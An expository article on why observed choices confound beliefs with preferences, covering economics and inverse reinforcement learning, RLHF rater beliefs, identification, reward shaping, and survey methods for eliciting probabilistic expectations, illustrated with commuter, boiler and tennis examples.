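# Combining stated beliefs with observed choices to infer human preferences for AI

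## Why a choice does not show what someone wants

Preference inference means trying to work out what people value from what they do. Economists use it to predict how people would respond to a new tax or toll, and machine-learning researchers use it to give AI systems goals that nobody knows how to write down. Both groups work mostly from choices, but a choice depends on what a person expects to happen as well as on what they want. Since the early 1990s, a growing number of economists have dealt with this by asking people how likely they think different outcomes are and combining the answers with their choices.

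A preference is how much a person values each outcome. Economists write preferences as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and machine-learning researchers call much the same thing a reward function. A belief, or subjective probability, is the probability a person gives to an event, whether or not it is accurate. Economists usually combine preferences and beliefs using expected utility. The expected utility of option *a* is the sum over *s* of q(s) × u(a, s), where *s* runs over the things that might happen, q(s) is the person's probability for *s*, and u(a, s) is how much they value what *a* leads to in that case. In this model, the person takes the option with the highest expected utility. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the idea to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which taught readers to weigh how likely a good or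 an evil was as well as how large.

Nothing in the formula requires q to be right. Two people with identical tastes will behave differently if one of them is misinformed.

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what someone chose, not from what they said they want. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) describes two versions of the idea. In 1938, Paul Samuelson imagined watching one person shop at many different prices. In 1974, Daniel McFadden made the idea practical by using one choice from each of many people with different tastes. The term has a clear meaning, Manski adds, when people know what their options will lead to, but most empirical work now concerns people who don't know this.

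### A commuter and a bridge

A commuter can get to work by road or by bridge. The road takes 40 minutes every day. The bridge takes 20 minutes, or 80 if there is a jam, and the commuter has to pick a route before finding out. Over many mornings, they take the road 73% of the time. These choices alone do not show whether they dislike the bridge.

An observer needs a rule that connects how much a commuter values each route with how often they take it, because someone who always took the better route would take the same one every day. The most common is the logit choice rule, which machine-learning researchers call softmax. Under this rule, people choose better options more often but not always, and the log-odds of a choice (the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the alternative's) are proportional to the difference in value. If each minute of advantage adds 0.1 to the log-odds,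 a commuter splits evenly between two equally good routes, takes a route that is 10 minutes better 73% of the time, and takes one that is 20 minutes better 88% of the time.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at this formula from different assumptions. Economists assume that the person always takes the best option, and that the behaviour looks random only because the person notices things the researcher cannot see, such as an errand near the road. Machine-learning researchers more often assume that the person directly prefers to vary their actions.

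For the commuter, the rule reads:

log-odds of taking the road = 0.1 × (expected bridge time + dislike of the bridge − 40)

The dislike is measured as the extra minutes of driving the commuter would accept to avoid the bridge. A share of 73% means odds of 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. So the bracket must equal 10, and expected bridge time plus dislike must total 50 minutes. The choices determine only that total, and how it divides between expected time and dislike depends on how likely the commuter thinks a jam is.

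| Chance the commuter gives to a jam | Expected bridge time | Dislike that fits the choices | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 26 minutes | 50 − 26 = 24 minutes | 0.1 × (26 + 24 − 40) = 1 |
| 50% | 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 minutes | 50 − 50 = 0 minutes | 0.1 × (50 + 0 − 40) = 1 |

The same choices fit a commuter who expects a jam one morning in ten and dislikes the bridge as much as 24 extra minutes of travel, and one who expects a jam every other morning, has nothing against the bridge and just wants to get to work quickly. The combinations in between fit equally well, with the dislike falling by six minutes for every ten-point increase in the expected probability of a jam. Observing another thousand mornings would not help, because all these combinations of belief and dislike predict the same 73% choice rate. Econometricians call this a failure of identification.

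The same problem arises in real experiments such as the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder, who can accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski considered six hypothetical proposers, combining two utility functions (one selfish, one that weighs both players' payoffs equally) with three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. Four of the six offer exactly half, including two selfish proposers who do so because they think a smaller offer is too likely to be rejected.

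### What economists usually assume

A structural model writes out a person's decision problem and estimates the preferences, and sometimes the beliefs, that generate their choices. The commuter's equation is a small example. A summary of behaviour, such as "takes the road 73% of the time", is reliable only while circumstances stay the same, but a structural model can, if its assumptions hold, predict what people would do under conditions nobody has yet observed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and has seldom changed the rate by much, so past variation offers little guide to the effects of a cut. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish drivers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what drivers would do under other taxes. They found that a lower car tax with a higher fuel tax could leave most Danes better off, raise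 more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

Before estimating preferences in this way, a researcher has to specify what people believe. The standard approach is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. The researcher can then infer the commuter's beliefs from traffic records, without having to ask. If the bridge jams on 10% of mornings, the researcher assumes the commuter believes the chance of a jam is 10%, and concludes that they dislike the bridge by 24 minutes.

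Manski thinks it is "hopelessly optimistic" to assume, as a general rule, that people's expectations are correct. People who form expectations face the same problems of inference as the economists who study them. Labour economists disagree about how much schooling raises earnings, so it is hard to see how teenagers deciding whether to stay in school could all know the answer. People also can't observe what would have happened if they had chosen differently. The commuter has the same problem. Someone who takes the road most mornings sees little of the bridge, and someone who gave up on the bridge after two bad jams may never learn that those were bad luck.

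The assumption is sometimes reasonable. Manski quotes the econometrician Hashem Pesaran as saying that it cannot hold outside "the tranquility of a long-period steady state", and a daily commute is about as close to that as ordinary life gets. Someone who has driven to work for twenty years may well have the odds about right. But people make most of the decisions that economists study, such as choosing a college, only once or twice.

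### An assistant with better traffic data

If nothing changes, both readings of the commuter lead to the same prediction, so the difference between them doesn't affect an app that only predicts the commuter's route. The difference matters when the assistant has traffic information that the commuter lacks.

Suppose live data show that the bridge is clear this morning, so crossing it takes 20 minutes, while the road takes 40. A commuter who dislikes the bridge as much as 24 extra minutes of travel is still slightly better off on the road, because the bridge is as bad as a 44-minute trip. A commuter who doesn't mind the bridge saves 20 minutes by taking it. The two commuters need opposite advice, even though their past choices are identical.

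The readings also lead to different predictions when the assistant only gives information. Suppose it truthfully tells the commuter that the bridge jams one morning in ten, and the commuter believes it. A commuter who already thought so will still take the road 73% of the time. For one who had thought the chance of a jam was 50%, the log-odds of taking the road fall to 0.1 × (26 − 40) = −1.4, so they will now take it only about 20% of the time.

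An assistant that assumed rational expectations would assume this second person knew the true rate of 10%. It would therefore mistake their error about traffic for a 24-minute dislike of the bridge and keep sending them down the slow road. An assistant that attributed the 73% to bad information could make the opposite error, and would push someone who really is frightened of the bridge onto it.

The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes two relevant goals for an AI system. One is to serve revealed preferences, by doing what a person's behaviour shows they prefer. The other is to serve informed preferences, by doing what the person would want if they were rational and well informed. Gabriel observes that the second goal means applying a corrective filter to observed preferences, so the approach is no longer strictly empirical. In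 the commuter's case, the filter has to replace the mistaken belief with the accurate one and leave the preference unchanged. An assistant can do this only if it has some way of telling the belief and the preference apart.

### How AI systems learn preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as recovering a reward function from behaviour that is optimal for it. A typical algorithm guesses a reward function, computes how someone with that reward function would act, and adjusts the guess until the result matches what people did.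 Route choice has been a popular application. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports a 16–24% improvement in route quality worldwide from a reward function for travellers. According to Rawat and Rust, that function had 360 million parameters and drew on 110 million trips. To compute how someone would act, an algorithm needs some assumption about what they expected to happen. Rawat and Rust point out that "model-free" methods, which learn from recorded sequences of events without estimating the probabilities behind them, implicitly assume rational expectations.

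Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's comparisons or ratings of its behaviour. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot easily demonstrate one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed raters pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers with the logit rule and trained the system to maximise it, using between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the process for language models in a statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train the model on good example answers. Raters then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to the comparisons.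 Finally, they train the language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. Lambert explains that RLHF is now one of several stages in the training that follows a model's first pass through large amounts of text, alongside methods such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

Ratings are choices too, and they also depend on beliefs. Liu and colleagues use an example from a public dataset in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The rater preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that such things change. A rater who thought Zuma was still in office might have chosen the other answer while caring just as much about the truth. A reward model given only the comparison cannot distinguish a rater who is misinformed from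 one who does not mind falsehoods.

### Manski's proposal

Manski concluded that economists should measure expectations instead of assuming them. Researchers would ask people what probabilities they assign to the events that matter for a decision, then use these answers together with their choices to estimate preferences. Economists had long held that one should "believe only what people do, not what they say", but Manski looked for a scientific basis for that rule and found little. His idea has since caught on, and *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Kosar and O'Dea, 2022) reviews a growing literature that uses such data in structural models.

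Asking the commuter for the percent chance that the bridge will jam tomorrow morning might be enough to infer their preference. If they act on the number they report, an answer of 10 suggests a dislike equivalent to 24 minutes, and an answer of 50 suggests none. The case for having AI systems that learn preferences from behaviour or ratings ask such questions too depends on whether the answers are closer to what people believe than the assumptions they would replace.

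## What choices alone can and cannot reveal

An observer could try to tell the two commuters apart without asking them anything, by offering each a choice between two bets. One pays $10 if the bridge jams, and the other pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads. A commuter who prefers the bet on the jam presumably thinks a jam is more likely than not. The statistician Leonard Savage built a general theory on this idea in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

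Savage imagined someone who can rank every conceivable bet and whose ranking follows a few consistency rules. One rule is that a choice between two bets depends only on the cases where their outcomes differ. Savage proved that such a person acts as if they had one set of probabilities and one utility function, and always took the bet with the highest expected utility. An observer can infer both the probabilities and the utilities from the person's choices. When two bets offer the same prize on different events, the person's choice shows which event they think is more likely. Once the observer has the probabilities, choices between gambles show how much the person values each prize. Manski points out that the rules put no limits on what the probabilities are, so someone with absurd beliefs about the bridge can follow all of them.

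### When the value of money depends on the event

The step from bets to beliefs works only if the prize is worth the same to the person whichever event occurs. Take a market trader who sells little on wet days, and so finds an extra dollar three times as useful in the rain. This trader thinks the chance of rain is 25%. To them, a bet that pays x dollars if it rains and y dollars if it stays dry is worth

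0.25 × 3x + 0.75 × y = 0.75 × (x + y)

Another trader puts the chance of rain at 50% and finds a dollar equally useful in any weather. To this trader, the same bet is worth

0.5 × x + 0.5 × y = 0.5 × (x + y)

Both traders prefer whichever bet has the larger total of x and y, so they make the same choice between any two bets. Savage's method assigns each of them a 50% belief in rain, which is wrong for the trader who needs money on wet days. That trader breaks none of Savage's rules, so offering more bets would not reveal the error.

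The same thing can happen with any probabilities, because choices depend only on the probability of each state of the world multiplied by the utility of what happens in it. An observer can lower the probability of rain, raise the utility of every outcome in the rain to match, and fit every choice as well as before. Savage's proof yields a single set of probabilities only because it assumes a prize is worth the same in every state. The economist Edi Karni has stressed that this assumption is a convention, which choices cannot confirm.

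The mathematician Robert Aumann raised the objection in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). His example was a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. The man thinks her chances are even, but he would rather bet on her survival than on a coin, because money would mean little to him without her. An observer using Savage's method would conclude that he thinks she is more likely to survive than not. Savage replied that the difficulty was serious, but that he could live with it until someone found a better theory.

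Aumann had met the problem in his own work. In 1963 he and Frank Anscombe published a version of the theory in which each state of the world leads to a lottery with known odds. *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach*, a page on the HET Website, an online history of economic thought, explains that utility in this version initially depends on the state. Anscombe and Aumann needed a further axiom to make it the same in every state.

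Later attempts to drop the assumption used other kinds of evidence. Jacques Drèze considered people who can influence the event they are betting on, since their efforts provide information that bets alone don't. Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind added people's preferences between hypothetical options whose probabilities the researcher specifies.

This matters little for a $10 bet on a traffic jam, because being late for work hardly changes what $10 is worth to the bettor. It matters more for illness, unemployment or the death of a spouse, which economists study a great deal, because these events can change the value of money a lot.

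### Choices with later consequences

Many decisions have effects over months or years. In 1987 John Rust studied a bus depot manager who had to decide when to replace engines. A homeowner faces a smaller version of this problem when deciding each autumn whether to keep or replace a boiler that may be sound, worn or broken.

Economists and machine-learning researchers both write such a problem as a Markov decision process. It has states s (the boiler's condition), actions a (keep or replace), a reward r(s, a) for each action in each state, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) that state s′ comes next. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, is the worth today of one unit of reward next period. To explain the owner's choices, p has to be what the owner believes will happen to the boiler, right or wrong. Three equations then link rewards and beliefs to behaviour:

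Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′), summing over next states s′

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over actions a

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / exp V(s)

Q is the long-run worth of an action, meaning its immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. V is the value of being in a state. Substituting the first line into the second gives the soft Bellman equation. Where an ordinary Bellman equation sets V to the largest Q, the soft version uses the log of a sum of exponentials, which is close to the largest Q when one action is much better than the others. The last line gives the probability of each action by applying the logit rule from the commuter example to long-run worth, scaled so that raising an action's Q by one adds one to its log-odds.

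Economists call this a dynamic discrete choice model. The three equations follow if the things that only the person notices add independent random amounts to the worth of each action, drawn from the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve. They also follow in maximum-entropy IRL, where the person gets a bonus for being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust show that this bonus equals the average random amount on the actions the person picks in the economists' model, so the two models predict the same behaviour. Economists also estimate rewards much as IRL does, by repeatedly guessing and adjusting.

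Such models can predict well when nothing changes. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues fitted one to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in data they had held back.

### Counting the unknowns

The boiler problem has three states and two actions. An observer who watches the owner for long enough learns how often the owner replaces the boiler in each state. The observer then has to infer 19 unknowns from these three numbers.

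| Unknown | How many | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 6 | 3 states × 2 actions |
| Beliefs about what comes next | 12 | 6 state–action pairs × 2 probabilities (the third makes the total 100%) |
| Discount factor | 1 | |
| **Total** | **19** | |

Watching more boilers would only measure the same three choice probabilities more precisely. Adding states increases the number of unknowns much faster than the number of choice probabilities. A problem with 100 states and two actions has 200 rewards, 19,800 free belief parameters and a discount factor to infer from only 100 choice probabilities.

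The log-odds between two actions equal the difference in their Q values, so choices reveal how much better one action seems to the owner than another in the long run. They don't show how much of that difference comes from rewards, beliefs or patience.

Knowing the beliefs and the discount factor would still leave six rewards to infer from three numbers.

### Equivalent rewards

Over a single winter, ignoring discounting, an owner with a worn boiler can replace it, which costs one unit, or keep it and run a 50% risk of a breakdown, which costs four. The log-odds of replacing are 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1, so this owner, the worrier, replaces the boiler 73% of the time. A second owner, the snob, doesn't mind breakdowns but dislikes having an old boiler in the house by two units, whether or not it fails. The snob's log-odds of replacing are 2 − 1 = 1, which also gives 73%.

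Both owners know the true breakdown rate, so asking them about it would not tell them apart. But suppose a new kind of service cuts the risk to 10%, and both know it. The worrier's log-odds fall to 0.1 × 4 − 1 = −0.6, so the worrier now replaces a worn boiler only 35% of the time, while the snob still replaces it 73% of the time.

The snob's rewards are the worrier's rewards with the cost of a breakdown moved to an earlier date. The worrier pays four units when the boiler fails, and the snob pays the expected amount, two units, on deciding to keep it. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of rearrangement reward shaping. The general formula is

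new r(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × h(s′) − h(s)

where h gives each state any number at all. Each step adds the discounted h of the state that comes next, and the following step takes it away again. Over a whole sequence of choices everything cancels except the h of the starting state, which the person cannot change. For the two boiler owners, h is −4 for a broken boiler and zero otherwise.

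Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that there is no further ambiguity when the observer knows the person's beliefs and discount factor. For any values the observer assigns to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour. One such reward function is the logarithm of the choice probabilities, which describes someone who ignores the future and likes each action as much as their choices suggest.

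In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied shaping as a way to give a learning system hints without changing what it should ultimately do. These hints leave the best behaviour unchanged in every environment if the designer bases them on the state that actually comes next. But when an observer infers a reward for each action, that reward depends on how likely each next state was when the choices were made. The snob's two units of dislike include the effect of the old 50% breakdown rate, and they stay at two when the rate falls.

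This can ruin a reward function learned from demonstrations. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged "ant". One method learned a reward that mixed the aim of the task with the conditions of training, and the ant failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs. Another method estimated the shaping term separately, and the ant used that reward to learn a new way to crawl. This separation is proven to work only when the outcome of each action is certain and rewards depend on the state alone, conditions that human preferences rarely meet.

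Some questions have the same answer under every equivalent reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that an observer can work out how much better one course of action is than another if the environment stays the same. For both boiler owners, always replacing the boiler is one unit better than always keeping it. Once the service arrives, the worrier does better by keeping the boiler and the snob by replacing it, but an observer cannot tell from the old choices which owner is which.

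### Assuming the missing information

Assuming rational expectations fills in the 12 unknown beliefs, and economists often fix the discount factor by assumption too.

Even with these assumptions, researchers have to decide what information people use. Manski compared three well-known studies of students' choices about college. One assumed that students look at the average incomes of earlier cohorts and ignore their own ability. Another assumed that they take ability into account and know how it affects earnings. A third assumed that they judge a college by their own test score and its students' average score. What researchers assume here can reverse their conclusion. If students ignore ability when forecasting their earnings, a researcher who assumes they consider it may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings.

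Rawat and Rust find that model-free IRL makes an unstated assumption of rational expectations. It does so by using the next states in the recorded data where the first equation requires the average value of the next state as the person expects it.

Suppose only 10% of worn boilers fail, but the worrier believes 50% do and so replaces theirs 73% of the time, which is log-odds of 1. A model-free method would have to fit those log-odds using the 10% breakdown rate. Even given that replacement costs one unit and that the owner doesn't dislike old boilers, it would estimate the cost of a breakdown at 20 units, because 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1. The true cost is four units, and more data would increase confidence in the wrong estimate.

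Researchers often get from three numbers to six rewards by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state, usually zero. This can be reasonable. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialised fiction by Peter Lee and colleagues, who assumed that a reader who gives up on a story gets nothing further from it. For the boiler, though, setting the reward for "keep" to zero in every state would mean that living with a broken boiler is as pleasant as living with a sound one. An observer who assumed this would conclude that the worrier enjoys buying boilers, and would expect the worrier to keep buying just as many after the service cut the risk.

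Models built on assumptions like these sometimes predict responses to new conditions. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment, and according to Rawat and Rust, it accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. This is good evidence for the model in that setting, but it does not show that its assumptions hold elsewhere.

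### Watching people in more than one environment

An observer who sees the boiler owners both before and after the service arrives can tell them apart. Let c be the cost of a breakdown and d the cost of replacing the boiler, less any dislike of an old one. The worrier's choices give two equations:

0.5c − d = 1

0.1c − d = −0.6

The solution is c = 4 and d = 1. The snob's log-odds are 1 in both cases, which gives c = 0 and d = −1.

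Cao and colleagues proved a general version. If an observer sees people with the same rewards act in two environments that differ enough, or with two different discount factors, the observer can infer those rewards up to a constant that does not affect choices. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same approach and, according to Rawat and Rust, proves that under a suitable condition, inferred rewards can carry over to new environments even when the data do not fully identify them.

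These proofs assume that people know how each environment works. If the worrier never hears that the service makes boilers safer, they will keep replacing 73% of worn boilers. An observer who assumes the worrier has heard will infer that c = 0 and mistake the worrier for the snob. Adding environments to a study is likely to add ones that participants don't know well, which makes it harder to assume their beliefs are accurate.

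### Inferring beliefs from a known goal

Conversely, an observer who knows what someone wants can learn about that person's beliefs from their choices. Professional tennis suits this kind of inference because a server presumably wants to win. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) studied whether elite players serve to the receiver's left, right or body. The relevant beliefs are about how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely the server is to win the rally if it does.

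Anderson and colleagues estimated these chances from the results of points, then calculated the best serving strategy. Nadal won about 71% of his service games against Djokovic, and they estimated that he would have won 91.5% with the best strategy if Djokovic had not adapted. They attribute the players' mistakes mainly to wrong beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, rather than to an inability to work out the best serve.

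The beliefs inferred from tennis players' serves depended on whether the server was assumed to be trying to win the whole service game, the current point, or just the current serve. Nadal won 79% of his service games against Federer. If he was trying to win each game, his serves imply badly pessimistic beliefs, under which he would have won only 64%. If he was playing for each point, they imply beliefs under which he would have won 81%, which is close to the truth. Across ten pairings of server and receiver, playing for the point fitted best in four, playing for the serve in three, and playing for the game in one. In the other two, a purely descriptive model fitted better than all three.

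The method also fits a single set of probabilities to both the serves and the results of points, so the estimated beliefs partly reflect what really happened. Few decisions outside sport have a goal as clear as winning, so algorithms that infer beliefs from everyday behaviour need some other restriction on what people might want.

### When people may not reason well

In the models so far, people have unknown rewards and perhaps mistaken beliefs, but they follow the logit rule. Real people also forget things, procrastinate and plan badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without knowing how well someone turns their wants into actions. They call the link between wants and actions a planner, which covers all of a person's reasoning, including biases and false beliefs.

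Any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer can freely choose the planner, the process that turns a person's wants into actions. The observer can pick a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. Even complete knowledge of how someone would act in every situation therefore does not reveal what they want.

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write an explanation out, and found that this doesn't help either. Any explanation of a person's behaviour has to be able to generate that behaviour, so it cannot be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come very close to that limit, because a program needs only a few extra lines to build them from a record of what the person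 does:

- The person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless.
- The person wants exactly what they do at each moment, and reasons perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do, and always gets it wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account of human biases would be longer than any of these, because it has to record many particular facts about how people go wrong. Their argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.

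A related result doesn't depend on the conjecture. The correct explanation of someone's behaviour has a reversed version, in which the person wants the opposite of everything they actually want and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever it receives. This version predicts the same behaviour, and its program is barely longer. An observer therefore cannot use simplicity to determine whether a person likes something or hates it. An AI system that picked the wrong explanation could work hard against the person it was trying to help.

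People still manage to infer one another's preferences, and they often agree about who is being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that an AI system would need some such assumptions too. The logit rule is one. It rules out all three absurd explanations if the observer also limits what the rewards can be, but it gives wrong answers when people repeatedly make the same mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking for a weaker assumption, and mention work in which a planner starts close to the logit rule, then adjusts to fit a person's systematic errors.

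Asking people for their beliefs would supply one part of the planner, and economists have estimators that can use the answers. But an answer is also behaviour, so it is evidence about a belief only if the observer assumes that people usually report what they think. That assumption allows mistakes that rational expectations would rule out. For example, a commuter can honestly report a 50% chance of a jam on a bridge that jams one morning in ten.

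## How surveys and experiments measure beliefs

The US Health and Retirement Study (HRS), which has interviewed older Americans since 1992, measures beliefs by asking for a number. The HRS (2020) questionnaire starts with a scale on which 0 means no chance and 100 means certainty. The interviewer uses the weather as an example. A respondent who thinks rain is very unlikely tomorrow might say 10 percent, and one who thinks there is a very good chance of it might say 80. Respondents then answer questions such as "What is the percent chance that you will live to be 75 or more?"

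This is a percent-chance question, the kind that might tell the two commuters apart. For most of the twentieth century, few economists would have asked one.

### How economists came to ask

In 1946 Fritz Machlup criticised economists who were interviewing businessmen about the costs and revenues they expected. Around the same time, the Federal Reserve Board began paying for an annual survey that asked households, in words, how they thought their finances would change. In 1955 a committee appointed by the Board to assess the answers doubted that they had much predictive value, except for those about plans to buy things. Thomas Juster also reached largely negative conclusions in 1964, after a long study. Manski thinks academic economists read too much into these episodes, because they came to distrust all data on expectations when the poor results came from vague verbal questions.

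In 1966 Juster proposed asking people for the probability that they would buy something, instead of whether they intended to buy it. He supposed that people asked whether they intend to buy a car within six months say yes when a purchase is likely enough to make "yes" the better guess. Someone with a 45% chance of buying and someone with a 5% chance would then both say no. His respondents instead chose from a list that paired phrases with odds, such as "almost sure (9 in 10)" and "slight possibility (2 in 10)". Their answers predicted later purchases better than yes-or-no intentions did. Some market researchers adopted the idea, but economists mostly ignored it for 25 years.

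Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, dates the shift towards probability questions in surveys to about 1990. The Bank of Italy's household survey has included them since 1989, and the US Health and Retirement Study since 1992. A large US survey of young people followed in 1997, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Survey of Consumer Expectations in 2013. People answered probability questions about as readily as verbal ones and used the whole scale from 0 to 100, though they usually rounded to a multiple of five or ten. When Manski began collecting such data in the early 1990s, sceptics had told him that people would refuse to answer or would say only 0, 50 or 100.

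Asking for numbers also makes different people's answers comparable. The General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, asks workers whether they are very likely, fairly likely, not too likely or not at all likely to lose their jobs. Psychologists have found that people differ a lot in what they mean by such phrases. If two commuters both call a jam "fairly likely", but one means 30% and the other means 50%, the same choices imply that the first dislikes the bridge by 12 minutes and the second doesn't dislike it at all.

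Some psychologists have objected that researchers should ask about uncertainty in words, because that is how people think about it. Most people prefer to describe their own beliefs in words, although they like to receive other people's as numbers. But in one study that Manski cites, nearly everyone was willing to give numbers when the situation called for it.

A numerical answer can still be ambiguous, since people sometimes say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea. After some questions, HRS interviewers therefore ask anyone who answered 50 whether they think the two outcomes are about equally likely or are just unsure about the chances.

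### Beliefs about a range of outcomes

A single probability is enough to describe a person's belief about whether a traffic jam will happen. But a household deciding how much to save faces many possible incomes, and its expected utility depends on the probability of each.

From 1993 to 2002, Manski and Jeff Dominitz ran the Survey of Economic Expectations, a telephone survey that covered income. In the 1993 version, interviewers asked respondents for the lowest and highest household income they thought possible over the next 12 months. Interviewers used the answers to choose four dollar amounts, then asked for the percent chance that income would be below each one, starting with the lowest. Someone might answer 10 for $40,000, 50 for $50,000, 80 for $60,000 and 95 for $70,000. These answers imply a 30% chance of an income between $50,000 and $60,000. The chance of being below an amount can't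 fall as the amount rises, so interviewers pointed out any answer that was smaller than an earlier one.

Asking for the lowest and highest incomes first also helps keep interviewers from influencing the answers. If an interviewer first asks about $20,000, a respondent who expects to make at least $30,000 may start to think that $20,000 is realistic.

Researchers fill the gaps between the four answers by fitting a curve. Dominitz and Manski assumed that each person's beliefs about income followed a log-normal distribution, a bell shape with a long upper tail. For each respondent, they chose the median and spread that best matched the four answers. People with the same median often had very different spreads, a difference that would not have been visible from a single question about expected income.

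The opening questions can also lower the response rate. In *Measuring and Interpreting Expectations of Equity Returns*, Dominitz and Manski (2005) compared two surveys that asked for the percent chance that $1,000 in a stock fund would be worth more in a year. In the survey that first asked for the fund's lowest and highest possible values, 27% of respondents gave no answer to the percent-chance question, partly because interviewers skipped it for anyone who couldn't answer the opening ones. In the survey without those opening questions, about 7% gave no answer.

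Researchers can also ask people to divide 100 percentage points among ranges, called bins. The New York Fed uses ten bins for inflation over the next year, running from deflation of 12% or more to inflation of 12% or more. Respondents see a running total as they type, and a message prompts them to correct it if it isn't 100. Someone might put 10 points on inflation of 0–2%, 60 on 2–4% and 30 on 4–8%. The midpoints of these bins give an average forecast of 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.7%. The Fed's researchers fit a curve to these answers too, using a triangle for people who fill only one or two bins.

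In two trials of the inflation question, about 1% of respondents gave answers that didn't add up to 100. Most people expressed some uncertainty when they had the chance, with 96% using more than one bin in one trial and 89% in the other.

A researcher can also fix the probability and ask for the amount. In one survey that Dominitz and Manski describe, finance executives were asked to name a stock-market return that they thought the market had only a one-in-ten chance of beating over the next year. The two economists thought it easier to ask for probabilities in a telephone survey of the general public.

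### What people mean by "expect"

Many surveys simply ask what people expect. Suppose the commuter thinks that the bridge will take 20 minutes with a probability of 40%, 30 minutes with a probability of 30%, and 80 minutes with a probability of 30%. "How long do you expect the bridge to take?" then has three reasonable answers:

- 20 minutes, the most likely time (the mode)
- 30 minutes, the middle of the distribution (the median)
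- 41 minutes, the average (the mean), which is 0.4 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.3 × 80

The road takes 40 minutes, so the bridge looks faster on the first two answers and slower on the third. A researcher who takes "30" as a mean would think the commuter expects a shorter trip over the bridge than they do, and would overestimate how much they dislike the bridge.

Professional forecasts are also ambiguous. Organisations usually ask forecasters to "predict" or "forecast" inflation without saying whether they want the mean, median or mode, so two forecasters with identical beliefs can give different numbers. Manski and two colleagues compared US forecasters' single predictions with the probabilities the same people had assigned to ranges of outcomes. The single predictions tended to be more optimistic than the mean, median or mode of the forecaster's own probabilities.

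Economists have also used the spread of predictions across forecasters to measure how uncertain each forecaster is. Manski calls this illogical, because a single prediction doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. For example, ten forecasters who all predict 2% may each be very unsure.

Survey questions can also be vague about their subject. The Michigan Survey of Consumers asks whether "prices in general" will go up. When New York Fed researchers had people think aloud as they answered, some were thinking of inflation and others of the prices they paid themselves. In a larger follow-up survey, people who thought of their own spending gave higher figures. Earlier surveys had avoided the word "inflation" in case ordinary people didn't understand it, but the Fed researchers found that using it brought answers closer to what economists mean, and adopted it.

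### Beliefs about the world and about one's own choices

Kosar and O'Dea follow Manski in separating beliefs about states of the world from choice expectations, which are people's stated probabilities of making a given choice. Whether someone lives to 75 is a state of the world, mostly outside their control. HRS interviewers also ask people under 62 for the chance that they will be working full-time after they reach that age, which is partly up to them.

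A researcher can't use a choice expectation in place of a belief about the world. If the commuter reports a 27% chance of taking the bridge tomorrow, the answer reflects both how likely they think a jam is and how they feel about the bridge. The same combinations of beliefs and preferences could explain both this answer and their past choices.

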